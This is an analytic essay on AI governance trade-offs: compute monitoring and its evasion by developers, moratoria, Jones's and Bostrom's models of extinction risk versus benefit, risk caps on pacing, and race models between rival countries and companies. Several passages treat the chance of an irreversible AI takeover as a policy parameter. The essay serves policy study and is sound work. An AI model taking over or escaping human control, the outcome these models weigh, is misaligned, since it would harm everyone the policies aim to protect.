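The intrusiveness of monitoring depends largely on the size of the clusters it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Monitoring the larger sites would mainly affect big companies, while including the smaller ones would also affect many universities and ordinary businesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring still smaller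 clusters, down to 16 H100 chips.

In the invented example, being ready is worth 0.9% of a good future at a 10% estimate. A 1% chance that the tools lead to permanent tyranny would cancel that benefit, if such tyranny is as bad as any other catastrophe. At a 90% estimate, the same chance would hardly matter. People with low estimates therefore have good reason to demand strict limits on the tools, such as covering only very large clusters and using checks that reveal only whether someone broke a rule.

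They might also reject kill switches, which let an authority disable chips. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include them. A sales register or a power meter gives a government information but no direct control. The Institute for Progress mostly recommends research and gathering information, which fits its criterion about misuse, though a government could still abuse the information.

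### Evasion as algorithms improve

Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. The Institute for Progress says training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a year and 1,000 in two years. By then, its data centre would be hard to tell from an ordinary building in satellite images. Developers may also learn to spread training across many small sites.

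*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators lower their thresholds when a new model matches earlier ones with less computing power. But lower thresholds cover more people with harmless projects. Restricting research into more efficient algorithms would slow the gains that make lower thresholds necessary, though enforcing that could require the monitoring of researchers that Clark describes.

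Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites should keep working longer, because inspectors can track each chip even if a project needs only a few. This is a good reason to start a register early, since each year without one adds to the number of chips that nobody can locate. Tracking would be useful even if the danger proved small, because it would help catch chip smugglers. According to CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, smuggling already undermines US export controls on a large scale.

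### A brake that governments use too soon

In the example, if the risk of catastrophe is 10%, slowing down without a warning loses 4.5% of a good future, five times what being ready to slow down gains. Someone who estimates the risk at 10% should therefore oppose building the tools if there is more than about a one-in-six chance that governments would use them without waiting for evidence.

Pressure to use them has grown quickly. Within seven weeks of the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down, and other major developers backed him (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing. It is hard to say whether this is haste or a reasonable response to new evidence.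 OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

Refusing to build the tools for a slowdown might not prevent a hasty one. The Institute for Progress reports that in August, 14 states were considering moratoriums on data centres and New York had paused permits for the largest ones. Such measures hold back harmless uses of AI along with dangerous research. The institute proposes that officials and companies agree in advance on what counts as unacceptable risk, and consider moving resources out of automated AI research only when a company crosses that line.

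People at both ends of the range could support setting a threshold for triggering a slowdown, though they would disagree about where to put it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would want it to require strong evidence, so that a minor scare doesn't trigger a slowdown. Someone who puts it at 90% would worry more that governments will treat preparation as a substitute for acting, and would want a threshold that companies have already crossed.

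## Moratoria and slowdowns

The 46% break-even for the hypothetical moratorium is based on the assumption that a halt loses 30% of a good outcome. Several researchers have built models that calculate this loss instead of assuming it. Their break-even points range from about 2% to 97%, depending on what people expect from AI and from safety research, and on whose interests they count.

### Trading extinction risk for growth

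Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but could kill everyone. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption per person at a yearly rate g and carries a yearly extinction risk δ. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Another year of AI is worthwhile while the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk, so society should stop when

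v(c) = g ÷ δ

In this formula, c stands for consumption, not policy cost, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v(c) at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year. It rises as people get richer, because they would lose more by dying and extra money is less useful to them.

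How fast v rises depends on risk aversion, γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If growth is 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year, g ÷ δ is 10, and consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, over which humanity runs a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, g ÷ δ is only 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so society should stop at once.

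The switch from continuing to stopping comes at a yearly risk of 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%, which is equivalent to 15% over ten years or 28% over twenty. Someone who puts the risk at 10% over the next decade would therefore continue, and someone who puts it at 50% would stop. If AI raised growth to only 5%, the switch would come at about 8% over a decade, and both would stop.

Greater risk aversion (γ) does not change the switching point, but it makes people stop AI much sooner when the risk is below that point. With a yearly risk of 1% and γ = 2, the best choice is to run AI for 4.5 years, which makes people 57% richer at a 4% risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the best choice is to run it for 2.4 years, at a 2% risk. People stop sooner because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now for the average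 American.

Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% risks for illustration. The simple model is also biased in favor of AI, because it assumes that incomes stop growing once society switches AI off.

### Longer lives change the answer

In a fuller version of the model, the only choice is whether to adopt AI and face a one-off extinction risk or never adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, above which a permanent ban is better than adopting AI.

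| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and 200-year lives | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption, more weight on the future | 91% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Unlimited consumption, 200-year lives, more weight on the future | 99% | 91% | 91% |

Someone with γ = 2 who puts the risk at 10% should want a permanent ban if AI brings only wealth, but should accept AI if it also doubles lifespans. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since both change how many years people live, and that extra years lose value more slowly than extra money.

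Giving more weight to future generations has opposite effects in the last two rows. It lowers the acceptable risk when only the loss from extinction grows, but if AI doubles lifespans, those generations benefit too, and the acceptable risk rises above 90%. That result depends heavily on the assumption that refusing AI is permanent. If medicine or a safer AI could double lifespans fifty years later, a ban until then would sacrifice far less and be worthwhile at a much lower risk. Jones leaves out this possibility, though he notes that it may be best to delay AI while safety work lowers the risk.

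### How long should people now alive wait?

Longer lives matter even more in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive today, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching now beats never launching when

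(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

In the break-even formula, a permanent ban removes all the risk but gives up 97% of the value of a good outcome, so it is worth having only if the risk of catastrophe is above about 97%. Even a 90% risk wouldn't justify it. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would drop to 33%, and a ban would be worth having at a risk of 90% but not at 10%.

Most proposals are for a delay, though, and a delay gives safety research time to work. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

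t = (1 ÷ k) × ln(p × (m₀ + k) ÷ (m₀ − m₁))

p is the risk of launching today, and k is the rate at which safety work reduces it. If the risk falls by 10% a year, for example, k is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If t is negative, launching at once is best.

In the table, the columns for 20%, 50% and 80% come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the formula gives the other two.

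| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 26 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |

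Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. Waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point, but 2.5% of people die in that time, half of whom would have lived to benefit from a launch, so waiting does more harm than good. If the risk instead falls by 90% a year, so little is left after two years that there is no reason to wait longer. Long delays make sense when progress is between these extremes, so that each year removes enough risk to justify waiting but the work takes many years.

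The formula also implies that people should launch once the risk falls to 19% if it is falling by 10% a year, or to 69% if it is falling by 1% a year. The 69% threshold follows directly from comparing 40 years of life with 1,400, though many readers will find it hard to accept.

Other assumptions can matter as much as the risk estimate. In the basic model, someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects it to fall by 1% a year should launch at once. If they value each future year 3% less than the one before, they should wait 29 years. If they also expect life after a launch to be twice as good, they should launch at once. If, in addition, each extra year of life is worth less to them than the last, they should wait 4.4 years.

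### The model overstates what a short delay loses

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.8% of the 8 billion people alive, but in his model 2.5% die each year. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away. A delay of a few years therefore loses only about a third as many lives as the model implies.

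This changes the advice at the low end of the range. If the risk falls by 10% a year and the death rate is 0.8%, someone who puts the risk at 10% should wait four or five years instead of launching at once, and someone who puts it at 50% should wait well over 15 years instead of about nine. So a delay of a few years looks good across the whole range even if only people now alive count, provided safety research makes steady progress.

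### Pausing late

Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. He expects safety work to go fastest after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people) but just before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, AGI already exists, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. The best pause then lasts 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

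A short pause between building AGI and deploying it is worth having across the whole range of risk estimates, and only its length depends on the estimate. Slowing down before AGI is more contentious. Consider a scenario in which AGI is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. Someone who puts the risk at 20% or 50% would prefer to skip those five years, build AGI now and pause for 1.3 years before deploying it. Someone who puts it at 80% would rather use all five years for safety work. Bostrom's motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth" therefore suits people in the middle of the range better than those at the top.

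Safety tests improve the outcome in all eight of his scenarios because developers can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. The gains are small, at most 3.6%, because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

### Whose interests count?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds all this alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about. He also thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. That is a guess, and it assumes people are more cautious than they are in Jones's model, where even people with γ = 3 accept a risk of about 27% to double their lifespans.

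Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This argument for a halt holds for any risk of catastrophe from 10% to 90%, because a person can object to someone else imposing a 10% risk of death on them even if the gamble is a good one.

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that counting years of healthy life leaves out other things people want, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim hopes of immortality. On Bostrom's figures, any gamble with more than a 3% chance of success is better than never trying, so a few generations of such gambles would probably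 have ended humanity.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this viewpoint as the whole of ethics, and that voters and governments give even less weight to people in future millennia. Another commenter agreed, citing falling birth rates and slow action on climate change as evidence that people care little about the distant future. Habryka answered that most politicians would still see the end of humanity as a disaster even if everyone alive had a happy life.

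A modest concern for humanity's survival lowers the risk at which a permanent ban beats launching now. That threshold would fall from 97% to 49% if each person valued humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of their own life, and a ban preserved it. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that p can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. This reading is a problem because his rule would then approve a launch certain to kill 96% of people so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years.

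The best length for a delay depends most on whether future generations count. If people die during a delay but humanity survives, their descendants can still benefit from AI, so the main risk of waiting is that another danger causes extinction first. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction (an invented figure) and safety work cuts the remaining risk from AI by 10% each year. The best delay is then 22 years for someone who puts the initial AI risk at 10%, 38 years at 50% and 43 years at 90%. A 20-year halt therefore holds up at all three estimates, whereas in Bostrom's basic model it is too long for all of them. This reasoning does not support a permanent ban, which would deprive future generations of AI's benefits too.

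### Four ways to slow down

Practical proposals are mostly less drastic than a halt of decades. The group behind *AI 2040* set out four options for the United States in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*:

- a temporary pause, in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable;
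- a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research;
- a cap on risk, such as 1% existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors as the judges.

The group would start with the pause because it needs little preparation, and work towards the cap. Its members think the government could impose a simple version today.

The options differ in how much they would slow AI if the danger turned out to be small. Minimum shares hold back every company's research whether or not it is dangerous, and most of the extra time comes early, when models are weaker and slowing down does less good. The nine-month rule has its largest effect if AI research is accelerating quickly, so people who doubt it will should expect the rule to change little, which makes it easier for them to accept. A cap on risk would restrict only companies that assessors consider dangerous, but assessors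 disagree about the danger as much as everyone else does. The AI Futures Project would average their estimates, but warns that a hostile government could use such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

The group illustrates what a cap might achieve with an example in which AI, at full speed, takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work. In this example, a cap that still keeps the United States ahead of China lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, a cut of about 47%. A cap that reduced lower levels of risk by the same proportion would break even at a takeover risk of about 2% if it gave up 1% of the value of a good outcome, and at about 10% if it gave up 5%. The group chose the example's numbers for illustration and says it is highly uncertain about them.

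A monthly cap on risk can also allow more total risk than it appears to. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months and 60% in 30 months. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

The group's members agree on aggressively pacing AI development once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think doing so now would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly.

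### What a slowdown can promise

A cap on risk and a limit on delay can conflict if safety research is less productive than the government hoped. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the AI Futures Project's example to work out when a government can promise both. His model caps risk at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and requires that no level of AI capability arrive more than 12 months late.

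Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers must halve its danger almost six times. If safety research is as productive as the fall from 75% to 40% implies, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to it, and the total is about 17 months. Development can take at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, it would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both the cap and the limit on delay.

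Gan then describes a policy that keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. For 12 months, the companies use all their computing power for safety research. Then they do the development they would have done at full speed, a year late. Their computing power quadruples in that year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. At the 69% level, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

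Under this policy, customers get no AI services for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value of those services over five years. Counting only those five years, the policy would break even at a baseline risk of about 14%. Counting later years too would make the break-even risk much lower. If safety research is as productive as the example implies, companies can meet the cap by studying safety for only 7.5 months before resuming development. That loses 4.1% of the five-year value and again leaves a risk of 8%.

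Slowing development works much worse if safety research achieves nothing, because it then only keeps dangerous models in use for longer. In Gan's model, minimum shares of computing power raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule that restricts AI research to older models, with a lag of 21 months, raises it by 16.8 points. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because companies with more chips pass through the dangerous stages faster afterwards. That result assumes that moving faster adds no danger of its own, which is doubtful.

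A 90% estimate is therefore a weak reason for a one-year slowdown if it rests on the belief that safety research is hopeless.

Gan also tests Bostrom's idea of pausing late. If early safety research fully protects later models, a 12-month pause works best at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If, as models improve, half of the early knowledge becomes useless and safety research becomes three times as productive, the best time to start the pause is about nine months in. But waiting until then gains little, since it leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

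All these figures depend on the AI Futures Project's guesses. Gan finds that the productivity requirements are the same whether the starting risk is 25%, 10% or 5%, as long as the government tightens the cap in proportion. Whether both promises can be kept therefore depends on how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

### The case for an international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the best-known case for halting advanced AI development altogether in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever built it. They argue that a halt in one country would not prevent this, because a company elsewhere could still build it. They want governments to enforce a worldwide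 ban on advanced AI, on the large computing clusters it needs and on research into better algorithms.

The treaty they propose has no end date, but they don't reject superintelligence permanently. As Bostrom describes their plan, humanity would first use genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people, who could then work out how to build superintelligence safely. MIRI's draft agreement also aims to prevent only its "premature" creation. Their position is consistent with Bostrom's model, given their inputs. At a risk of 99%, the model's best choice is never to launch if safety work makes no progress, to wait about 36 years if it lowers the risk by 1% a year, and to wait about 16 years if it lowers the risk by 10% a year.

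Some people with much lower estimates of the risk also support an indefinite moratorium. They argue that it would be wildly irresponsible to expose humanity to even a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Another argument for a moratorium is that governments can lift it if it proves unnecessary, whereas extinction is irreversible. This is a good argument for a halt of a few years, but a weaker one for a halt of several decades, because most people alive today would die before governments discovered that it was unnecessary.

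### The case against

Bostrom worries that a temporary halt would become permanent. Officials might keep postponing the restart, or public hostility to AI might make restarting politically impossible, and under a strict worldwide ban nobody else could continue the work. At 0.8% deaths a year, a ten-year halt gives up roughly 8% of a good outcome for people now alive. If the halt removes 80% of the risk of catastrophe, it breaks even when that risk is about 10%. If the halt also has a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent, which would give up 97% of the good outcome, the break-even risk doubles to about 20%. Someone who puts the risk at 90% can ignore this possibility, while someone who puts it at 10% should oppose the halt unless it has a firm end date or a clear condition for restarting.

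A halt could also lead companies to relocate to countries with weaker rules, and an exemption for national security could shift AI development to the military, where there is less public oversight. Bostrom shares the worries that the race could speed up after a halt ends and that enforcement could become tyrannical.

If governments halt AI development too early and the halt seems to achieve nothing, they may be less willing to stop when the danger is real. Bostrom also lists the possibility that a campaign for a halt fails, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave the warning are discredited. But he accepts that a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by leading funders and governments to support safety research as a milder alternative.

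These objections are mostly about how a government carries out a halt, so their strength depends on its design. An industry-wide rule with audits and a two-year limit would avoid several of them, but nearly all would apply to an indefinite ban driven by a public backlash against AI in general.

### How long, and with whom?

A simple calculation distinguishes short halts from long ones. It counts only the people alive today who would die before the benefits of AI arrived, not lost growth or the dangers of enforcement.

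| Length of halt | Share of a good outcome given up | Break-even if it removes half the risk | Break-even if it removes a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8% | 1.6% | 14% |
| 2 years | 1.6% | 3% | 25% |
| 10 years | 8% | 15% | 63% |

If safety research works well, halts of one or two years hold up across the whole range of risk from 10% to 90%, but the verdict on a ten-year halt changes just inside that range. If safety research works badly, the verdict on all three halts changes within the range.

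The estimated risk of catastrophe matters more when choosing between a short and a long halt than when choosing between a short halt and none. Suppose a two-year halt has removed half the risk, and governments are considering another eight years, which would give up a further 6.5%. For someone who initially put the risk at 10%, it is now 5%, so the extension would be a mistake even if it removed all the remaining risk. Someone who began with an estimate of 90% still faces a 45% risk and should support the extension if it would remove more than about a twelfth of that risk.

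A country can't halt AI development alone for long without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The downside of such a pause is small enough that people who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and people who put it at 90% can both support it, if the extra months go into useful safety work.

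A year's delay is unlikely to be enough for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 90%. In Gan's earlier model of two rival countries, a mutual pause was better than a solo one mainly because it could last longer, and the AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could buy years or even decades. But a mutual pause needs stronger enforcement, is harder to end and leaves more unused computing power for a race if it collapses. People who put the risk at 10% have reason to want any agreement to be short and easy to leave, but people who put it at 90% fear that those terms would make it fail.

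An indefinite halt by one country is hard to defend whether the risk of catastrophe is 10% or 90%. It would remove only the danger from that country's own companies, give up their share of the benefits, and let whoever continued developing AI decide when to build superintelligence.

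## Racing to stay ahead of a rival

People who favour racing think a country should not slow down alone. They argue that if a rival will build advanced AI anyway, caution only changes who takes the risk, and the rival may be more careless or use AI to oppress people. President Trump briefly made this case in September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help address the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

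### An example with two possible winners

Suppose a country can race or be cautious. If it races, it has an 80% chance of building advanced AI before its rival, and the risk of catastrophe is p whoever wins. If it is cautious, it wins only 50% of the time but halves the risk from its own AI. Its own safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and the rival's safe win v. Racing is better when

0.3 × (1 − v) × (1 − p) > 0.25 × p

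The left side is the gain from winning more often. Racing raises a country's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. That increase matters only if AI goes well, and only to the extent that the country's own win is better than its rival's. The right side is the safety that racing gives up, since a cautious country wins half the time and then removes half the risk.

If the rival's safe win is worth 0.3, racing is better when the risk is below about 46%. If it is worth 0.8, racing is better only below about 19%. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

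| Choice | Rival's safe win | Risk 10% | Risk 50% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Be cautious | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Race | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Be cautious | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

For almost any view of the rival, racing is right if the risk of catastrophe is 10% and wrong if it is 90%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should race unless they value the rival's safe win at more than about 0.91. Someone who puts it at 90% should be cautious unless the rival's win would be more than six times as bad as a good outcome is good. Between these extremes, how bad losing would be matters as much as the risk. At 30%, for example, racing is right for someone who values the rival's win at 0.5 and wrong for someone who values it at 0.7.

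A careless rival strengthens the case for racing, but the size of the lead matters more. Even if a rival's win were certain to end in catastrophe, racing would be better only when the risk of catastrophe is below about 55%, because a cautious country still wins half the time. With v at 0.3, the threshold would be 17% if caution lowered the chance of winning only to 70%, and 81% if caution lowered it to 20%.

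The claim that caution only changes who takes the risk is correct if caution doesn't make one's own AI safer. The right side of the inequality is then zero, and racing is better at any risk below 100%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, a "suicide region" in which players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Someone who puts the risk at 90% because they think safety work is hopeless therefore has no reason to slow down alone and needs an agreement that stops both sides.

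The example also assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on what the country does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that its benefits may be smaller than they look. If the rival sped up in response, and the country's chance of winning by racing fell from 80% to 65%, the threshold would fall from 46% to 30%.

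### Competition can create the risk

In the example, p is fixed before anyone chooses. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the original model of an AI race, in which the risk comes entirely from the competition. Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds AI first, and its AI works safely with probability s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between them.

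Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

Teams choose full safety if this is more than 1. With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%, although both could have chosen no risk. With five teams, the risk is 80%.

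The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case where skill matters more (μ = 2).

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Teams know only their own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The model is awkward for people who cite a high risk of catastrophe and also want to race. If their estimate is high because they expect a race, racing is part of the cause, and friendlier relations or a merger of teams would lower the risk.

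Risk in the table is lowest when teams know nothing about each other, which also seems to count against transparency. But the teams in that model choose once and cannot respond to what they see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, and reaches nearly the opposite result. The longer a company can hide its internal progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for both to hold back. Companies watch and respond to each other, so the second model seems the better guide to disclosure rules.

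### When each side should pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply the same kind of reasoning to two countries. Each either pauses, which removes all risk from its own programme, or races, which makes it faster but gives its AI a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. They fix that 15% and vary three other things: how bad a catastrophe would be, how far apart the countries are, and how much of the benefit goes to the winner. They also vary how predictable the race is. Four situations can result:

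- Both countries pause, because a catastrophe would be so bad that each would pause even if the other raced.
- Both countries race, because each fears losing more than it fears a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level and a small burst of speed could decide the race.
- The outcome depends on trust. Each country would pause if it expected the other to pause, and race if it expected the other to race.
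- The leader pauses, because it will probably win anyway, while the country behind races in the hope of overtaking it.

Suppose the countries are level, the race is fairly predictable and a rival's safe win is worth nothing. At a 15% risk of catastrophe, a country should pause if its rival does, as long as a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad, the country should pause even if its rival keeps racing.

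The formulas of Roussel and colleagues can also be used to vary the risk while holding everything else fixed, including the speed gained by racing. For level countries, the thresholds are as follows.

| Value of a catastrophe | Rival's safe win | Both race below | Both pause above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39% | 64% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 27% | 55% |
| −1 | 0 | 19% | 47% |
| −1 | 0.3 | 14% | 38% |
| −5 | 0 | 6% | 22% |
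| −5 | 0.3 | 5% | 17% |

Between the two thresholds, a government should pause only if it can trust its rival to do the same. In the top row, a government that puts the risk at 10% should race, one at 50% should pause if it can be sure its rival will too, and one at 90% should pause whatever the rival does. If a catastrophe is much worse than losing everything, as in the bottom two rows, even a government at 10% should want a mutual pause.

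A pause is harder to sustain when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries behaved alike, and each country values both a catastrophe and a rival's safe win at 0. The leader should pause whatever its rival does once the risk exceeds 29%, and would still win 62% of the time if the rival raced. The country behind should keep racing until the risk reaches 68%. So if both countries put the risk at 50%, the leader may pause while its rival keeps racing.

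Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence has the opposite effect, because it makes sprinting less likely to decide the outcome. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the thresholds in the top row from 39% to 26% and from 64% to 36%.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would make a mutual pause more plausible. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and the new safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. Trump's remarks in 2026 suggest that the leading country's government still fears losing the race more than losing control. The model also includes only a full pause or a race, leaving out the slower, more careful development that most company leaders now say they want.

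### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

People who think racing is inevitable usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and a promise to slow down is worthless unless someone can punish cheating. Roussel and colleagues credit Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, with the argument that the AI race is a problem of trust. On this view, a race raises the danger of losing control of AI and of war between great powers, so each side would rather slow down if it believed the other would too. Reassurance can then be enough to get both sides to slow down, which makes ways to verify an agreement more useful.

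Both descriptions can be right at different levels of risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that competition drives two companies to keep going when the risk is low relative to the profits from further development. When the risk is relatively high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. A negotiator who puts the risk at 10% may therefore insist on penalties, while one who puts it at 50% may think good information is enough.

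For companies that care only about profit, though, the risk has to be very high before trust becomes the main problem. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company keeps developing as long as development raises its profits at a faster rate than it adds risk of losing them all. If development raises profits by 10% a year, the company stops only once the risk reaches about 10% a year, or 63% over a decade. The company ignores the harm to everyone else, so someone who puts the risk at 10% or even 50% over ten years shouldn't count on the profit motive alone to stop development.

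Faster safety progress makes restraint more attractive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models companies that can avoid all risk by advancing only as fast as safety research does. Suppose racing together would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year. If safety research allows half of full speed, advancing together at that pace is more profitable than racing only if racing carries a risk of at least 5% a year, or about 39% over a decade. If safety research allows nine-tenths of full speed, the threshold falls to 1% a year, or about 10% over a decade. Safety research that keeps up with AI could therefore make companies willing to slow down across almost the whole range from 10% to 90%. They would still have to coordinate, because neither company may gain by slowing down alone, even when slowing down together would be more profitable for both.

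The heads of two leading AI companies have described a problem of trust. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to reach.

Doubt about a rival's good sense can be enough to keep companies racing. In another version of the *Racing to Ruin* model, each company suspects that its rival may never stop, whatever the danger. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or never. If it is high, two sensible companies almost always stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because a company that can quickly see its rival stop has a reason to wait and stop second.

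### Chip export controls

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Institute for Progress lists tighter controls as a low-regret policy because a longer American lead would give the country more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research.

Suppose that, in the invented example, controls raise America's chance of winning from 80% to 90% if it races, and from 50% to 70% if it is cautious. If a rival's safe win is worth 0.3, racing is better than caution only when the risk of catastrophe is below 29%, compared with 46% without them. If the controls had no other effect, they would raise expected value by 0.06 at a risk of 10%, 0.12 at 50% and 0.10 at 90%.

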